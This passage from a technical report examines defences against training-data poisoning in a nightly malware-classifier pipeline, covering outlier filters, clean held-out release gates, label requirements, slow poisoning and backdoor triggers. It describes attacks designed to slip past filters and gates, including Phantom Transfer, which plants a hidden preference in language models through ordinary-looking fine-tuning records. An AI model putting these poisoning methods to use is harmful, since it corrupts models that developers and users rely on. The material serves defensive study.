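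Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak when they applied the method directly to images, so the filter needs a trained model. A trial model trained on the suspect batch may have learned the trigger, which makes poisoned records easier to distinguish. An older, trusted model would save the extra training run, but it has not learned the trigger, so it may represent a file with the trigger much like any other file.

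### A test on a malware pipeline

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz tested a filter in a setting close to the running example. They combined Windows programs with records from EMBER2024, a public dataset of malware features, and removed near-duplicates. They used 40% of the data to train the defender's first classifier, 20% as the incoming feed, 20% to train the filter and 20% for the final test. Each part was half malicious and half benign.

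The attacker in the study takes working malware and adds material from benign programs without breaking it. The added material can be whole sections of a file or entries in the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses. The attack is "gray-box", meaning the attacker knows roughly which features the defender uses but cannot see the defender's model or private data, so the attacker tests the altered files on a stand-in classifier trained on public data. To measure the damage, the team added the poisoned files, labeled as benign, to the defender's training data and retrained the classifier.

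The filter has three decision-tree models. One examines the distribution of bytes in a file, another its text strings and library names, and the third its structure. A file enters the training data only if all three agree on its label. Against the most heavily altered files, with eight added imports and eight added sections, the filter stopped 95.6% of the poison and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structural model alone stopped 94.2%, while the other two stopped 25.0% and 18.4%.

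Those heavily altered files were not the most damaging, as the results without the filter show:

| Material added to each poisoned file | Poison in training data | Recall | False alarms on benign files | ROC AUC | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned files | 0% | 0.947 | 3.2% | 0.992 | 0.597 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 0.860 | 0.9% | 0.992 | 0.794 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 0.934 | 2.1% | 0.993 | 0.674 |
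| 2 imports, 2 sections | 5.24% | 0.935 | 2.1% | 0.993 | 0.678 |
| 5 imports, 5 sections | 6.68% | 0.930 | 1.9% | 0.992 | 0.701 |
| 8 imports, 8 sections | 6.73% | 0.931 | 2.0% | 0.992 | 0.700 |

The attack with two added imports used the least poison and did the most harm. It lowered recall, the share of malicious files that the classifier catches, from 94.7% to 86.0%. The study gives no combined filter rate for this attack, so the 95.6% figure cannot be applied to it. The results section describes import changes as highly detectable by the structural model, but the conclusion describes only heavier changes as easy to detect.

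The added imports may not have caused much of the damage. Judging by the evasion figures, the stand-in classifier already missed about 31% of the malware before any alteration, and adding two imports raised this to only 32.6%. Most of the poison in this run was therefore probably malware that already looked benign. Performance remained stable when the team added altered files with correct labels, so the harm came from the wrong labels.

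The decision threshold, the score above which the classifier calls a file malicious, also rose from 0.597 to 0.794, which probably accounts for some of the lost recall. The ROC AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9918, so the poisoned classifier ranked files almost as well as before. The study does not explain the new threshold, but the team had tuned the original classifier for few false alarms. If they did the same with data that included malware labelled benign, the threshold would have had to rise above many of that malware's scores. Resetting it on clean data might recover much of the recall, although ROC AUC covers all possible thresholds and can hide damage at the strict ones.

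The experiment was also small, with 12,500 files, which would leave about 2,500 for the final test, half of them malicious. A drop of almost nine points in recall is much too large to be chance, but the drops of one or two points in the other runs could be partly due to it. The team also poisoned the data only once, whereas someone attacking a nightly pipeline can try again the next day.

### What the filter would do to one night's batch

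Suppose 1% of the malware company's 10,000 nightly records are poisoned and the filter performs as it did against the heavily altered files. The filter catches 95.6% of the 100 poisoned records, or about 96. It also rejects 15.5% of the 9,900 clean records, or about 1,535, so only about one in seventeen rejected records is poisoned.

This is a base-rate effect: when poison is rare, even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. In general,

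*P(poisoned | flagged) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)*

where *π* is the poisoning rate, *t* the share of poison that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate. The result here is 5.9%, and it falls to 3.0% if only 0.5% of the records are poisoned. For half of the flagged records to be poisoned at a 1% poisoning rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 15.5% to about 1%.

At 100 files a day, the company's reviewers would need more than two weeks to examine the records flagged in one night. The configuration file shown earlier holds any batch with more than 100 flagged records, so with this filter it would hold every batch. The company could instead skip the review and train without the flagged records. This would cut the poisoning rate from 1% to about 0.05%, but the company would lose 1,535 clean records a night, probably including many from new malware families.

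The total number of flagged records is also an unreliable sign of poisoning. A night without poison would produce about 1,550 flagged records, with a standard deviation of 36 from chance alone, and the poisoned night would produce about 1,630. A night with more new malware than usual could easily cause the same increase.

The structural model might be more useful by itself. It misclassified 5.7% of files in the final test, so comparing its predictions with the incoming labels would flag about 94 poisoned records and 570 clean ones. But the model examines file structure, which this attack changed. An attacker who knew about the model could choose a different method.

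### Attacks designed to pass the filters

In 2018, Koh and colleagues tested existing poisoning attacks against five outlier filters. None got past the filters, so they designed three that could. The attacker added poisoned records equal to 3% of the training data, and the defender removed the most unusual 5% of each class. For a spam classifier trained on 4,137 Enron emails, about 124 poisoned emails raised the error rate from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%.

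The attacks place poisoned records in tight groups. A record with several near-copies beside it is not isolated, so the nearest-neighbour filter accepts it. Removing exact duplicates does not help, because the attacker can make small random changes to each copy. Grouping need not weaken the attack. For two common types of linear classifier, the team proved that if a varied set of poisoned records can produce a certain model, copies of two records, one from each class, can produce it too. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that any point between two acceptable records is also acceptable.

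An attacker can calculate the limits of a filter based on class averages in advance, because adding 3% poison hardly moves the averages. The attacker then searches within those limits for the most harmful records. One of the three attacks starts by choosing a model that makes many errors on test data but few on the training data. It then looks for poisoned records that would lead training to that model. Because the resulting model fits these records well, a filter that removes badly fitted records leaves them in.

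These results are for linear classifiers and an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. A person might also have noticed some of the poisoned emails, since their word counts need not correspond to readable sentences. But an attacker needs much less knowledge just to group poisoned records together. The ransomware samples that misled VirusTotal were also similar but not identical.

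In 2026, Draganov and colleagues created Phantom Transfer, an attack that is harder to filter. It gives a language model a preference through records that each look ordinary. They had a model give short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts, with a hidden instruction to favour a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then discarded answers that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target or in which another language model detected any positive sentiment towards it. The remaining records included a temperature conversion and a definition of a software interface. The team fine-tuned other models on these records and asked them to name their favourites, wording the question in fifty different ways. Most of the models now named the target much more often, whereas models trained on answers produced without the hidden instruction almost never did.

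The team tested eleven defences, including a control that removed 10% of records at random. They checked word frequencies and used a language model as a judge, each with and without inside knowledge of the attack. They also had another model paraphrase every answer, and they trained a classifier on examples of the poison. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other outlier filters used representations from a separate text model. Neither the word check nor the judge flagged more than 6% of the poisoned records, and both flagged clean records about as often.

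After records were removed at random, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers. Filtering by a judge with a full description of the attack reduced this to 64%, and paraphrasing reduced it to 60%. Some reductions from these two defences were larger, although the paper calls them marginal. For the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. After spectral-signature filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini still named Reagan in 78% of its answers. The classifier trained on the poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

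Unless stated otherwise, every record in these datasets was poisoned. This makes the results for activation clustering and spectral signatures hard to interpret, since both methods expect a poisoned minority among clean records. The attack's success depended on the share of records poisoned, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 records among 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 among 10,000. A backdoor version worked with half the records clean, but someone who supplies 1% of a feed has much less influence. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes on one supplier's dataset, because the supplier may control all of it. The team used only short answers and did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. They recommend also auditing the finished model, which sometimes revealed the attack.

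### Is effective poisoning always detectable?

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, claim to prove that effective poisoning can always be detected. Their proof covers a narrower kind of attack than the results above and assumes a defender with more information, so it need not contradict them.

One test builds on conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. For each possible label, the method calculates a p-value, which is the share of examples, counting the new one, that are at least as unusual as the new input would be with that label. Labels with a p-value above a chosen level *ε* go into the set. The defender makes one set using data known to be clean and another using the suspect data. If the two sets have no label in common, the test flags the input.

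The proof defines an attack as effective on an input if the attacker's label is the only one in the suspect set and does not appear in the clean set. The two sets then cannot overlap. With two independent clean datasets, this would be unusual. Each set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, so both contain it with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)². The chance that they have nothing in common is therefore at most

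*1 − (1 − ε)²*

or 9.75% when *ε* is 5%. An effective attack thus produces a result that clean data rarely would. The definition does much of the work here, since an attack counts as effective only if it produces the separation that the test looks for. An attack can be useful in practice without meeting this definition.

The experiments show the difference. In CIFAR-10, the team placed a small patch on some images as a trigger. When they poisoned at least 0.1% of the images, the test missed only 1% to 2% of images with the trigger and flagged at most 1.6% of clean ones. At 0.002%, the attack still succeeded on 69% of images with the trigger, but the test missed 48% of them. (The team chose new images to poison on each pass through the data, so these rates understate how many images they altered in total.)

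The malware company could meet one of the proof's assumptions by keeping a trusted clean dataset, although the required size is unknown. It would have trouble meeting another, exchangeability, which means that the order of the clean records doesn't affect their statistics. Malware changes over time, so Monday's files and Friday's are not interchangeable. A new malware family could make the two label sets separate even without an attack.

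The company also doesn't know the trigger, whereas Esfandiari and colleagues measured detection on held-out images after adding the patch themselves. The company could instead train the suspect model on half of the nightly batch and run the test on the other half, which might contain some of the attacker's records. This could expose malware that has the trigger and the wrong label, because the clean model would classify it as malicious and the suspect model as benign. It would miss the clean-label attack that uses harmless programs, since both models would correctly classify those programs as benign. The models would disagree only about malware containing the byte string, which the attacker has not yet sent.

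The team did detect one clean-label attack, called Witches' Brew, which changes a few training images slightly so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. The attack succeeded in 35% of 100 trials, and the test missed 9% of attacked images with a false positive rate of 3%. But those trials used the attacker's chosen images, which a real defender would not know. The team also says its definition does not directly cover attacks that add new records to create a false association, and adding records is the main way an outsider can tamper with the malware company's feed. The test also needs a model trained on the suspect data, so it is closer to trial training than to a filter that runs before training.

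## How does re-evaluation on a clean held-out dataset work?

The pipeline tests the finished model for damage on a clean held-out dataset, whereas filters check the records for poison. If the night's batch harmed the model generally, the candidate model should misclassify more of the held-out files than the current model does. But the test needs many labelled files to distinguish a small loss of accuracy from chance, and an overall score can hide a severe loss on one kind of file.

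### Three kinds of repeated test

The evaluation gate tests every model on the same files, so any difference in score comes from the models. If the code and settings are also unchanged, the difference comes from the new training data or from randomness in training, since many training methods start from random numbers. The company can measure this randomness by training twice on the same batch. If the two models' scores differ by 0.2 points, a nightly drop in score of 0.2 points is not evidence of poisoning.

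A team can instead keep one model fixed and test it every month on newly collected files. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) suggests this as a way to detect drift. A falling score means the files have changed or some of the new labels are wrong. This test cannot reveal poison in tonight's batch, because the fixed model has never trained on it.

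Some teams also rerun an unchanged model on an unchanged dataset. Every verdict should match the previous run, except for rare rounding differences between machines. A mismatch can mean that someone has swapped the model file, that a software update has changed how the pipeline extracts features, or that a server has loaded an older version of the model. The test works best if the files are processed in the same way as customers' files and the team compares individual verdicts, since two different models can have the same total score. It cannot detect new poisoning, because the model has not been trained since the last run, and a model that already had a backdoor will give the same verdicts as before.

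### Training with and without the suspect data

Reject on Negative Impact, one of the filters in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, applies the evaluation gate's comparison to single records. The defender trains one model on a set of records *T* and another on *T* plus the suspect record *Q*, then compares their errors on held-out examples:

*impact(Q) = errors(T + Q) − errors(T)*

If adding the record causes many more errors, the defender rejects it.

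The method dates from 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested it on SpamBayes, a filter that learns how often each word appears in spam (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). Their "dictionary attack" sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels these emails as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

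To measure an email's impact, the team drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trained the filter with and without the email, and repeated this five times. Adding any of the dictionary emails made the filter recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, while adding ordinary spam made it recognise at most 4.4 fewer. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails and flagged none of the 120 ordinary ones. The small training sets helped, because one message among 21 is almost 5% of the data. One file among the malware company's 10,000 is only 0.01%, so its effect would usually be too small to measure.

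The method failed against a targeted attack in the same study. The attacker wants to block one future email, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target emails. The held-out messages did not include the bid, so the attack emails lowered the test score no more than ordinary spam did.

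Ten years later, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested the method on Drebin, an Android malware classifier, against an attack that spreads its effect over many records, so that each does little harm alone. A successful attack used 77 poisoned apps on average. The method finished in time for 97 successful attacks and stopped none of them. A variant that also measures the effect on the attacker's target stopped 15%. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that this variant assumes the defender already knows the target.

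Testing a whole batch at once solves the problem of small individual effects, because the effects of all the poisoned records add up. It may also require no extra work. If the malware company trains each candidate on all earlier data plus tonight's batch, the current model is the one trained without that batch, and the evaluation gate already compares it with the candidate. After a blocked release, the current model is older, so the comparison covers more than one batch. Batch testing doesn't fix the other weakness, because an attack on a file outside the test set still leaves the score unchanged.

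### How many labelled files does the test need?

If a model has a true accuracy *a* and the test set has *n* files drawn at random, the standard deviation of the model's score is

*√(a(1 − a)/n)*

The sampling error in measured accuracy is largest when the true accuracy is 50%. For that case, *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) calculates that testing on 10,000 examples gives a score within one percentage point of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For a classifier with 97% accuracy, the same number of examples gives a score within about a third of a point. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many examples.

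ease.ml/ci, the system that Renggli and colleagues built, lets a team write a release condition and then calculates how many labelled examples the test requires. One such condition is that the new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one, with an error of no more than one point. The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of *n* independent results, each between 0 and 1, exceeds its true value by *ε* or more:

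*P(error ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)*

If the team will accept a probability *δ* of such an error, it can set the right-hand side equal to *δ* and solve for *n*:

*n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)*

For an error of one point (*ε* = 0.01) and a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it (*δ* = 0.0001), the test set needs about 46,000 labels. This covers errors in one direction, which is enough if the company only worries about overestimating a model. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) covers both directions by using ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), which raises the number to about 49,500.

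These numbers are high partly because the inequality holds for every possible accuracy, including 50%. If the company could assume that its classifier was about 97% accurate, a normal approximation would give about 4,000 labels for the same *ε* and *δ*. But a poisoned model may be much less accurate, so the company should not assume this. ease.ml/ci can first use a rough estimate to establish that accuracy is high, then run a smaller precise test based on that result.

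Renggli and colleagues found that many of their users could provide 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month, because two to four engineers can label that many examples in a day at two seconds each. A suspicious program takes longer to judge. At 100 files a day, the malware company's reviewers would need more than fifteen months to label 46,000, so the company must get most of its labels another way or reduce the number it needs.

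### Why a test set wears out

The formula above is for one model. Testing several models increases the chance that one of them will get a misleadingly high score. If the company tests *H* models and nobody who influences the next model learns the results, it can divide the permitted error probability equally among the models, using *δ/H* for each. For 32 models, about one a day for a month, the number of labels required rises from 46,000 to 63,000.

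The requirement is much higher if developers learn whether each model has passed. A developer who sees a failure changes something and tries again, and a change that happens to suit these particular test files is more likely to pass. After many attempts, the surviving model may owe part of its score to the test set's quirks. To allow for this, Renggli and colleagues count the possible histories. Each test has two outcomes, so *H* tests can produce 2^*H* sequences of passes and failures, and each sequence could lead the developer to a different model. The test has to be reliable for all of them, so *δ/H* becomes *δ/2^H*:

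*n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)*

For 32 models, this gives 157,000 labels. The number of labels required grows slowly, with the logarithm of *H*, if the company withholds results, but rises by about 3,500 with each additional test if it reveals them. The table also includes results from the formulas for a full year of nightly models.

| Models tested on one set | Labels for an error of 1 point | Labels for an error of 5 points |
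|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46,000 | 1,800 |
| 32, results withheld | 63,000 | 2,500 |
| 32, results revealed | 157,000 | 6,300 |
| 365, results withheld | 76,000 | 3,000 |
| 365, results revealed | 1,311,000 | 52,000 |

Using a new test set for each of the 32 models would also be safe but would take about two million labels.

In an automated pipeline, test results can influence later models even though no developer redesigns the model each morning. Engineers may adjust the settings after a failure, and if training continues from the current model, a model that passes becomes the next night's starting point. An attacker who is also a customer can see whether a new version has arrived and therefore whether the last batch passed. That attacker could increase the amount of poisoned data until releases stop, then reduce it slightly. In their 2021 paper on data quality, Renggli and colleagues name the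 worst-case analysis as their method's main limitation. The analysis treats the developer as an adversary trying to overfit to the hidden test set, which is a reasonable assumption for a pipeline under attack.

Renggli and colleagues also offer a compromise in which developers learn of every failure, but the system requires a new test set as soon as a model passes. All earlier models tested on the current set must therefore have failed, so only one history of results is possible at each step, and 63,000 labels are enough for up to 32 tests. This suits a team whose models seldom pass. The nightly classifier usually passes, so the company needs the reverse policy, which ease.ml/ci also allows. Developers learn of every pass, and the set is retired after the first failure. By the same reasoning, 76,000 labels would last for a year or until the first failure, whichever comes first. But an attacker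 could force the company to replace the set by sending a batch bad enough to make the model fail, so the company would need a spare set.

These guarantees may demand more labels than most teams need. Zhang and colleagues say the worst-case analyses may be too conservative in practice. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) say the standard correction for testing many models is too strict when most changes are improvements or when the models are highly correlated, and they propose corrections that account for the correlation. Successive nightly models should be highly correlated because they share most of their training data.

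The simplest rule is to replace a test set after a number of tests fixed in advance. ease.ml/ci sends an alarm when the set reaches its limit, and developers can then use the old files to study errors and improve the model. Hubis and colleagues' system compares the model's error on a validation set, which developers can inspect freely, with its error on a hidden test set. A growing gap between the two means that developers have overfitted to the validation set and should replace it. The hidden set needs replacing when the system can no longer guarantee that the model's score on it is close enough to the true value. Even an unused set needs replacing if its files no longer resemble those that customers receive.

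### Comparing two models on the same files

The evaluation gate only has to determine whether a candidate is less accurate than the current model, not measure its exact accuracy. Estimating the two accuracies separately takes more labels than necessary, because the errors in both estimates add up. For 32 comparisons with an error of one percentage point, the basic version of ease.ml/ci would need 267,000 labels if results are withheld and 642,000 if they are revealed.

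Testing both models on the same files requires far fewer files than giving each model its own set, because files on which they agree don't affect the difference in their scores. Suppose the current model and the candidate disagree on 200 of 10,000 test files. With only two possible labels, exactly one model is right about each of the 200. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is roughly a coin toss, and the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 files. That is 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.24 if each model had its own random set of 10,000 files. The company also needs labels only for the 200 files, which its reviewers could examine in two days.

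Renggli and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for models that disagree on no more than a share *p* of files. With results withheld, the number required is

*n = (ln H + ln(4/δ)) / (p · h(ε/p))*

where *h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u*. If the models differ on at most 10% of files, 32 tests take 29,000 labels with results withheld and 67,000 with results revealed. A team that labels only the disagreements needs 2,188 labels for each new model, about three hours' work at five seconds a label. The figure of 2,188 makes no allowance for repeated use. Dividing *δ* among 32 withheld results would raise it to about 2,900.

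The team tested the system on eight models that one group had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. The basic formula required 44,268 labelled examples to compare the models to within two points, but the organisers had released only 5,509. Because successive models' predictions differed on at most 10% of examples, 5,509 was enough for two of the three conditions tested. For the third, which revealed results to developers, the team had to widen the error tolerance to 2.2 points. All three conditions selected the seventh model, which was consistent with the models' accuracy on the test data, although the eighth did better on the developers' own data.

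The amount of disagreement is useful even before anyone labels a file. If the candidate usually disagrees with the current model on 2% of files and tonight disagrees on 9%, the batch has had an unusual effect. ease.ml/ci can reject a model based on the disagreement rate alone. An attacker trying to cause thousands of false alarms would struggle to stay within such a limit. But a new malware family could also change many verdicts, so the company should check some of the files whose verdicts changed before blaming an attacker.

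Measured differences are often too close to the limit to show clearly whether a model passes. ease.ml/ci calculates a range of plausible values for the difference and returns "unknown" if the range includes the limit. The team decides in advance whether to treat this result as a pass or a failure. A gate meant to stop poisoning should normally treat it as a failure, although this blocks some good models.

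### Scores for each slice

Suppose the company's test set has 10,000 files, and 200 of them, or 2%, belong to one spyware family. A poisoned batch reduces the classifier's accuracy on this family from 95% to 75%. The classifier now misses another 40 files, so overall accuracy falls by

*0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points*

When two classifiers with about 97% accuracy are tested on separate sets of this size, their scores differ by no more than about 0.47 points in 95% of comparisons through chance alone, so the loss is within sampling error. Comparing them on the same files might reveal the loss, but a gate with a 0.5-point tolerance would still pass the model. The loss is much clearer in the family's own score. An accuracy of 95% on 200 files has a sampling error of about three points either way, so a 20-point fall is far too large to be chance.

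Each slice needs enough files for a useful score. If the company samples at random, a family that makes up 0.1% of the feed will have only about ten files among 10,000, and one extra error will move its score by ten points. The company can instead collect 200 files from each of 50 families or program types. It can still calculate an overall score by weighting each slice by its share of real files:

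*a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₀a₅₀*

where *aₖ* is the accuracy on slice *k* and *wₖ* is its share of the files that customers receive.

More slices also mean more false alarms. If each of 50 independent slices had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would raise an alarm on 92% of nights. Lowering each slice's chance to 0.1% reduces this to about 5% of nights. For a slice of 200 files with 95% accuracy, a change of about five points would then set off the alarm, which would still easily catch the spyware attack.

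Different kinds of error also need separate scores. In the malware study by Dolejš and colleagues, recall fell by almost nine points while ROC AUC barely changed, so a gate that used only ROC AUC would have passed the poisoned classifier. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, propose a rule that avoids this problem by accepting an update only if no measure falls by more than its own permitted margin and at least one improves. The measures can include the share of sick patients that a test identifies, the share of healthy patients it clears, and the same figures for subgroups. A nightly malware gate could apply such margins to recall, false alarms and every slice but drop the requirement for an improvement, because requiring one every night would block models that were just as good as the current one.

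The company can only score slices it has thought to define. An attacker who wants to protect one program, or any file with a secret trigger, can leave every slice's score unchanged.

### Slow poisoning and the anchor model

An attacker can also stay within the tolerance by spreading the damage over many nights. If the gate lets each candidate score up to 0.5 points below the current model and each night's poison costs 0.3 points, every candidate passes. After 30 retrainings, the classifier has lost

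*30 × 0.3 = 9 points*

and has fallen from 97% to 88% without failing a test.

Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may win approval by being almost as good as the last one, and after several such approvals the latest drug can be much worse than the first. Feng and colleagues studied what happens when a manufacturer keeps updating a model in medical software under an automatic approval policy. One policy compares each update with the model now in use, as the gate above does, while another compares it with the first approved model. In simulations with a constant patient population, accuracy regularly declined under simple policies that did not control errors across the whole series of tests.

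Repeated testing contributes to the deterioration. If a test wrongly approves 5% of unacceptable models, it will approve about 18 of 365 unacceptable candidates in a year. Feng and colleagues designed two policies that keep the number or proportion of bad approvals low across all the tests. In the simulations, both policies reduced the deterioration and still approved most of the improvements. Their method tests each update on newly collected data, which a company with one fixed test set does not have.

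Comparing every candidate with the anchor model as well would stop the gradual decline in accuracy early. If candidates may score no more than one point below the anchor, the slow attack fails on about the fourth night, when the total loss reaches 1.2 points, though chance may shift this by a night or so. The company needs both comparisons because, if the classifier has improved from 95% to 98% since the company chose the anchor, the anchor test alone would let the next candidate fall to 94%.

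An anchor limits the total damage but does not prevent it. The attacker can reduce accuracy by 0.9 points and stop, or concentrate the damage on one family. A family that makes up 2% of the test set could lose 45 points and still reduce overall accuracy by only 0.9, so the company should compare every slice with the anchor too.

Anchors also become outdated. After six months, the anchor may detect only 90% of the latest malware because it was never trained on those files. A candidate with 92% accuracy on them would pass easily, even if a clean candidate would have reached 96%. The company should therefore compare candidates with the anchor on files from the period when the anchor was accurate, and set a separate minimum score for newer files. It will also have to replace the anchor occasionally. If it does so every three months and allows each new anchor to be one point worse than the last,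 a patient attacker could still reduce accuracy by four points a year. Comparing candidates with the first anchor as well would reveal this decline.

Some drops in performance on an old anchor are harmless. For example, a classifier may stop detecting malware that no longer circulates because the training data no longer includes it. A failed anchor test shows that performance has fallen on certain files, and someone then has to find out whether drift or an attack caused the drop.

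### Building a clean test set

Poisoned test data can reverse the gate's decisions. Suppose the company draws 10,000 test files at random from a nightly feed, and 0.5% of the feed's records are malware that an attacker has managed to get labelled benign. About 50 of the test files will be mislabelled malware. A poisoned classifier that has learned to label these files benign will score half a percentage point higher than a clean classifier that classifies every other file the same way. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the gate could begin to reject clean models in favour of poisoned ones.

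The company could keep the test set separate from the feed by obtaining benign programs directly from their publishers and malware from its own investigations of infected machines. The contractors who settle disputes in the nightly feed should not also label the test files, and two reviewers should independently examine each disputed file. If the same antivirus engines supplied all the labels for both sets, an attacker who misled them would corrupt both the training data and the test set.

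Test files must also stay out of later training batches. The malware feed may deliver a copy of a test file, or a version with a few changed bytes, months after the company chose that file. A model trained on such a copy can classify the test file correctly by memorising it. Before each nightly training run, the pipeline should remove records that match or closely resemble test files.

Developers should not see the test files. Hubis and colleagues separate developers from labellers in ease.ml/meter, which encrypts the test set so that only labellers can decrypt it and gives developers limited signals about the results. Renggli and colleagues also separate the team that supplies the test set and chooses the release conditions from the team that builds the models, although they accept that in a small organisation the same people may do both.

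The company's reviewers can examine only 100 files a day, so it cannot label everything by hand. It can start with files whose origin settles their label, such as a program downloaded from its publisher, then accept labels on which many engines have agreed for a long time, and leave the disputed files to its reviewers. The reviewers should also check a random sample of the undisputed labels. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest are wrong.

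### Freshness and trust

Malware labels often become more accurate over time. To test its attack, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* added features to apps that the Drebin dataset listed as benign, then submitted 19,632 altered apps to VirusTotal. VirusTotal classified 7,785 of them as malicious. According to the paper, antivirus products had probably learned to detect these apps after Drebin's creators labelled them. The result shows that a label that looks settled can later change, but not that 40% of the dataset's benign labels were wrong, because several altered apps could come from the same original.

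The malware-detection company could wait 60 days, scan each file again and add it to the test set only if the verdict has not changed. This gives antivirus companies time to discover malware that they missed. But the test set then contains nothing from the last 60 days, so it cannot measure how well a candidate model detects the newest malware, and detecting that malware is the main reason for retraining every night. An attacker could also target a malware family that appeared last week, knowing that the test set does not include it yet.

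A practical compromise is to keep two sets. A large set of older files with settled labels determines whether a candidate passes. A small set of recent files, all examined by the company's own reviewers, provides an early warning. If the reviewers spend a fifth of their time on it, they can label 600 files a month. At 95% accuracy, a score on 600 files has a sampling error of about ±1.7 points, so the recent set will reveal only large failures. A poor result on it should send the candidate to a reviewer instead of blocking it automatically, because some of the labels may still be wrong.

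The company can make these labels more useful by choosing files on which its models disagree. ease.ml/ModelPicker, which Renggli and colleagues describe in their data-quality paper, does this for a stream of unlabelled data. Given several trained models, it selects examples to label so that the best model can be found with as few labels as possible. The company could use it to compare the candidate, the current model and the anchor on the latest files. But files chosen for disagreement are harder than average, so they are better for comparing models than for making a simple estimate of accuracy.

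Refreshing the main set gradually makes mistakes easier to notice. The company might replace a twelfth of the files each month, after running the current model and the anchor on the outgoing and incoming files. If the two models score 97% on the old files and 91% on the new ones, the new files may be harder, or their labels may be wrong. The company should investigate the difference before using the new files to judge a candidate. It should also rescore the candidate and the current model on the revised set, because otherwise a change in the files could look like a change in the model.

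## Which poisoned models pass a clean held-out test?

A poisoned model passes a clean held-out test when its extra errors fall on inputs that are missing from the test set or too rare in it to noticeably affect the score. Backdoors and attacks on a single file usually meet this condition. Attacks on a group of inputs may not, because they often cause errors outside the group too.

### A limit on the change in accuracy

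Suppose a poisoned classifier gives the same verdicts as a clean one except on a set of inputs that makes up a share *q* of the test distribution, the population of files from which the company draws its test set. In the worst case, the clean classifier is right about all of these inputs and the poisoned one is wrong about all of them. Their accuracies *a* and *a′* therefore satisfy

*|a − a′| ≤ q*

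If *q* is 1 in 100,000, accuracy can fall by at most 0.001 percentage points. A gate with a tolerance of 0.5 points allows a drop 500 times as large.

The test set may not contain even one of these inputs. A random sample of *n* files includes at least one with probability

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

A test set of 46,000 files, the number needed earlier to measure one model's accuracy to within a percentage point, has about a 37% chance of including at least one affected file. The company would need about 300,000 files for a 95% chance. Even if the test set included an affected file, the error would look like an ordinary mistake, since a classifier with 97% accuracy misclassifies about 1,380 of 46,000 files.

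For a secret trigger, *q* is practically zero. An attacker who picks eight random bytes has 2⁶⁴ strings to choose from. If files consisted of random bytes, the chance that at least one of 46,000 one-megabyte files contained the chosen string would be about 1 in 400 million. Real files aren't random, but an attacker can check that a string is rare before using it.

After deployment, the attacker decides how often the trigger appears, so a classifier that is 97% accurate on the company's test files can still miss 90% of the malware the attacker sends.

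### Side effects outside the target

The limit holds only if the poison changes nothing else, and real poisoning often does. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, separate the two kinds of harm. Target damage *T* is the rise in the error rate on the inputs that the attacker cares about, and collateral damage *C* is the rise on all other inputs. If the targeted inputs make up a share *q* of the test distribution, overall accuracy falls by

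*qT + (1 − q)C*

The argument from *q* holds when *C* is zero. When *q* is small, even a slight collateral effect can outweigh the intended damage, because it applies to nearly the whole test set.

The paper introduced the subpopulation attack, in which the attacker tries to raise the error rate for one natural group of inputs. Its target is broader than a single input but narrower than the whole model. The attack needs no trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter anything after training. The attacker trains a model on a separate dataset similar to the victim's and uses that model's internal representations to sort the records into 100 clusters. The attacker then picks a cluster and adds records from it to the victim's training data with a wrong label.

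The table gives average results for the five worst-hit groups in each of three datasets, when the attacker added about as many poisoned records as each group already had. The group shares are approximate because they come from average group sizes.

| Dataset and task | Group's share of the data | Rise in errors in the group | Resulting loss of overall accuracy | Rise in errors outside the group |
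|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, recognising objects | 0.7% | 61.6 points | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace, classifying gender from photographs | 0.5% | 38.5 points | 0.2 points | 2.9 points |
| IMDB, classifying film reviews | 1.1% | 12.9 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

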